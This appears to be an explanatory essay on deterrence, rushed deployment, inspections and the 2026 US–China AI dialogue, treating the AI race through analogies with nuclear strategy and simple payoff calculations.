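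Mueller describes ways to make a threat of retaliation more believable. Leaders can make public promises that would be embarrassing to break, or put likely targets near civilians so that an attack would seem more likely to escalate. The second method would make hostages of a government's own citizens. He also mentions automatic retaliation, which would be especially reckless for protecting an AI project, because an ordinary software fault can ruin a training run and look like sabotage.

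### Rushed deployment as a counterpart to launch on warning

A state that fears losing its missiles in their silos may fire them on warning of an attack, and one that fears losing its AI project may similarly be tempted to use the system before it has finished testing it, or to start recursive self-improvement early. This parallel is an inference from the nuclear record. The closest argument in the AI literature is the more general one that competition makes developers careless. Brundage observed in 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had policies that let them relax their safeguards if competitors did. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) likewise argues that racing means giving up some safety for speed.

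The temptation to deploy early depends on what an attack would destroy. Suppose a working system has a value of 100 and a disaster has a value of -500, and three more months of testing would reduce the chance of disaster from 10 percent to 2 percent. Deploying now has an expected value of 40, and deploying after the tests has an expected value of 88, so the developer should wait. But if the developer sees more than about a 55 percent chance that an attack will destroy the project during those months, deploying now looks better.

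A developer with stored copies and spare chips can recover from an attack, so it has much less reason to rush, just as a state with mobile missiles has less reason to launch on warning. If an attack would destroy only a quarter of the project's value, waiting would be worth 66 units even if an attack were certain.

The comparison with launch on warning has limits. Leaders have minutes to decide whether to launch, but they might have weeks to decide whether to deploy an AI system. A rushed AI system, unlike a finished missile, might also be useless or harm its owner first.

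### Inspections, rewards and limits

Mueller cites Japan in 1941 as a state that started a disastrous war because it was desperate about its position. He thinks Chinese leaders facing a decisive loss in the race to AGI might feel similarly. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think preventive war is especially plausible if a state won't or can't credibly promise not to use AGI to dominate others. Reassurance is meant to make waiting seem less dangerous to a rival that might otherwise attack.

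Inspections could show that nobody is attempting a recursion, but Vaynman and Volpe doubt that AI inspections can work like nuclear ones. An inspector can check a nuclear power plant while learning little about the country's army, but checking an AI model might require access to its algorithms and training data, which could reveal military weaknesses and trade secrets. They propose instead that leading states and companies form an "AI cartel" with common standards, such as distinct hardware for military systems, so that others can tell those systems from civilian ones. This could make AI weapons easier to limit, but it wouldn't show whether a commercial laboratory was close to superintelligence.

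Kreps is more hopeful about checks from outside, such as tracking chips and measuring electricity use. These can show how much computing a site does, but less about its purpose. China, the less exposed side, would also give up more by accepting them, because it would lose some of its secrecy, while American companies already publish much of this information.

A government can also reward its rival for restraint. Mueller recommends rewards that continue only as long as the recipient behaves well. The fuel oil that North Korea received under the Agreed Framework worked this way, although the agreement collapsed after eight years. A state could sell its rival online access to an AI model, since it can cut off that access later. It shouldn't hand over the model's weights, because it can't take them back.

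Limits on training would need a threshold that both sides can measure. CNAS warns that AGI might not arrive at a clear moment visible to outsiders, so a limit on compute would be easier to check than a ban on AGI. Another option is to leave data centers deliberately vulnerable, as MAIM's supporters suggest. Mueller thinks this would be difficult in the United States, because many private companies own the data centers and much of the industry has backups.

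### The US–China dialogue on AI

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI, but not about inspections or limits on training. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their officials to arrange more talks. The first session took place in September as part of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng led the session.

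After Xi's visit to Washington later that month, the two governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. They differ mainly in that the American one uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence".

Neither announcement defines an incident. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says one likely example is an AI agent breaking into a website in either country. Both governments would first have to make their companies report such incidents, and then agree on which were serious enough to pass on.

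A channel like this could prevent some mistakes. If a Chinese company's agent accidentally damaged an American data center, Beijing could explain the accident before Washington treated it as sabotage. But a government that had ordered sabotage could offer the same explanation, so the channel would work much better if the two sides also exchanged technical evidence. American diplomats reassured India and Pakistan in 2019, but the United States and China have no obvious outsider to do the same for them.

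On November 10, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before their release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance.

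The governments set the next round of the dialogue for November 27, according to a Taiwanese news report, 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Trump and Xi expected to meet at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

Nothing announced by late November rules out attacks on data centers. India and Pakistan's 1988 agreement not to attack each other's nuclear installations is closer to what an exposed side needs. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that without agencies able to evaluate models and set thresholds, the leaders' support will produce "a channel rather than a process".

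Other American actions make reassurance harder. The new chip restrictions came only days before the Shenzhen meeting, and TechRadar reports that they also cover advanced chips that Chinese organizations rent in data centers abroad. Mueller expects a suspicious rival to give such actions more weight than friendly words.

### Why the less exposed side would agree

China's long nuclear exposure suggests that the less exposed side rarely gives up its advantage voluntarily. The United States negotiated arsenal limits with Moscow, which had a comparable arsenal, but never signaled that it accepted mutual vulnerability with China. China became less exposed by building more missiles.

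The same history shows that an exposed state can survive for decades without an agreement. The United States did not attack, and as long as China seemed unlikely to strike first, American leaders had no deadline for deciding. AI would be different if leaders believed the first state to reach superintelligence would win permanently, because an exposed state might not have decades to wait.

The less exposed side could change its mind if it feared its own technology. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate the case for racing with a game between two states. If both hold back, each gets 3 units. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets nothing. Each state therefore does better by racing, whatever the other does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject this picture, partly because racing increases the risk of catastrophe even for the likely winner.

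If the added danger of racing lowers a state's payoff by 1.5 units, racing alone brings 2.5 units, less than the 3 from mutual restraint, and racing against another racer brings 0.5. A state should then hold back if it is more than 50 percent confident that its rival will too. Even a state with a well-hidden project might accept inspections to gain that confidence. But this works only if its leaders take the danger seriously. If they think it lowers their payoff by only half a unit, racing is still the better choice whatever the rival does.

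The exposed side could also offer something in return. Chips are the most obvious thing Washington could offer Beijing, but it has been tightening its restrictions on them. Chinese companies may not want the chips it does allow. Bessent said they had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips while China tried to develop its own.

Beijing might be more willing to trade away the secrecy of its sites if it expected to lose that secrecy anyway. Private analysts have already followed the construction of one large Chinese data center in commercial satellite images. But Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thinks China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up. If so, Beijing may prefer to keep its sites hidden for as long as it can.
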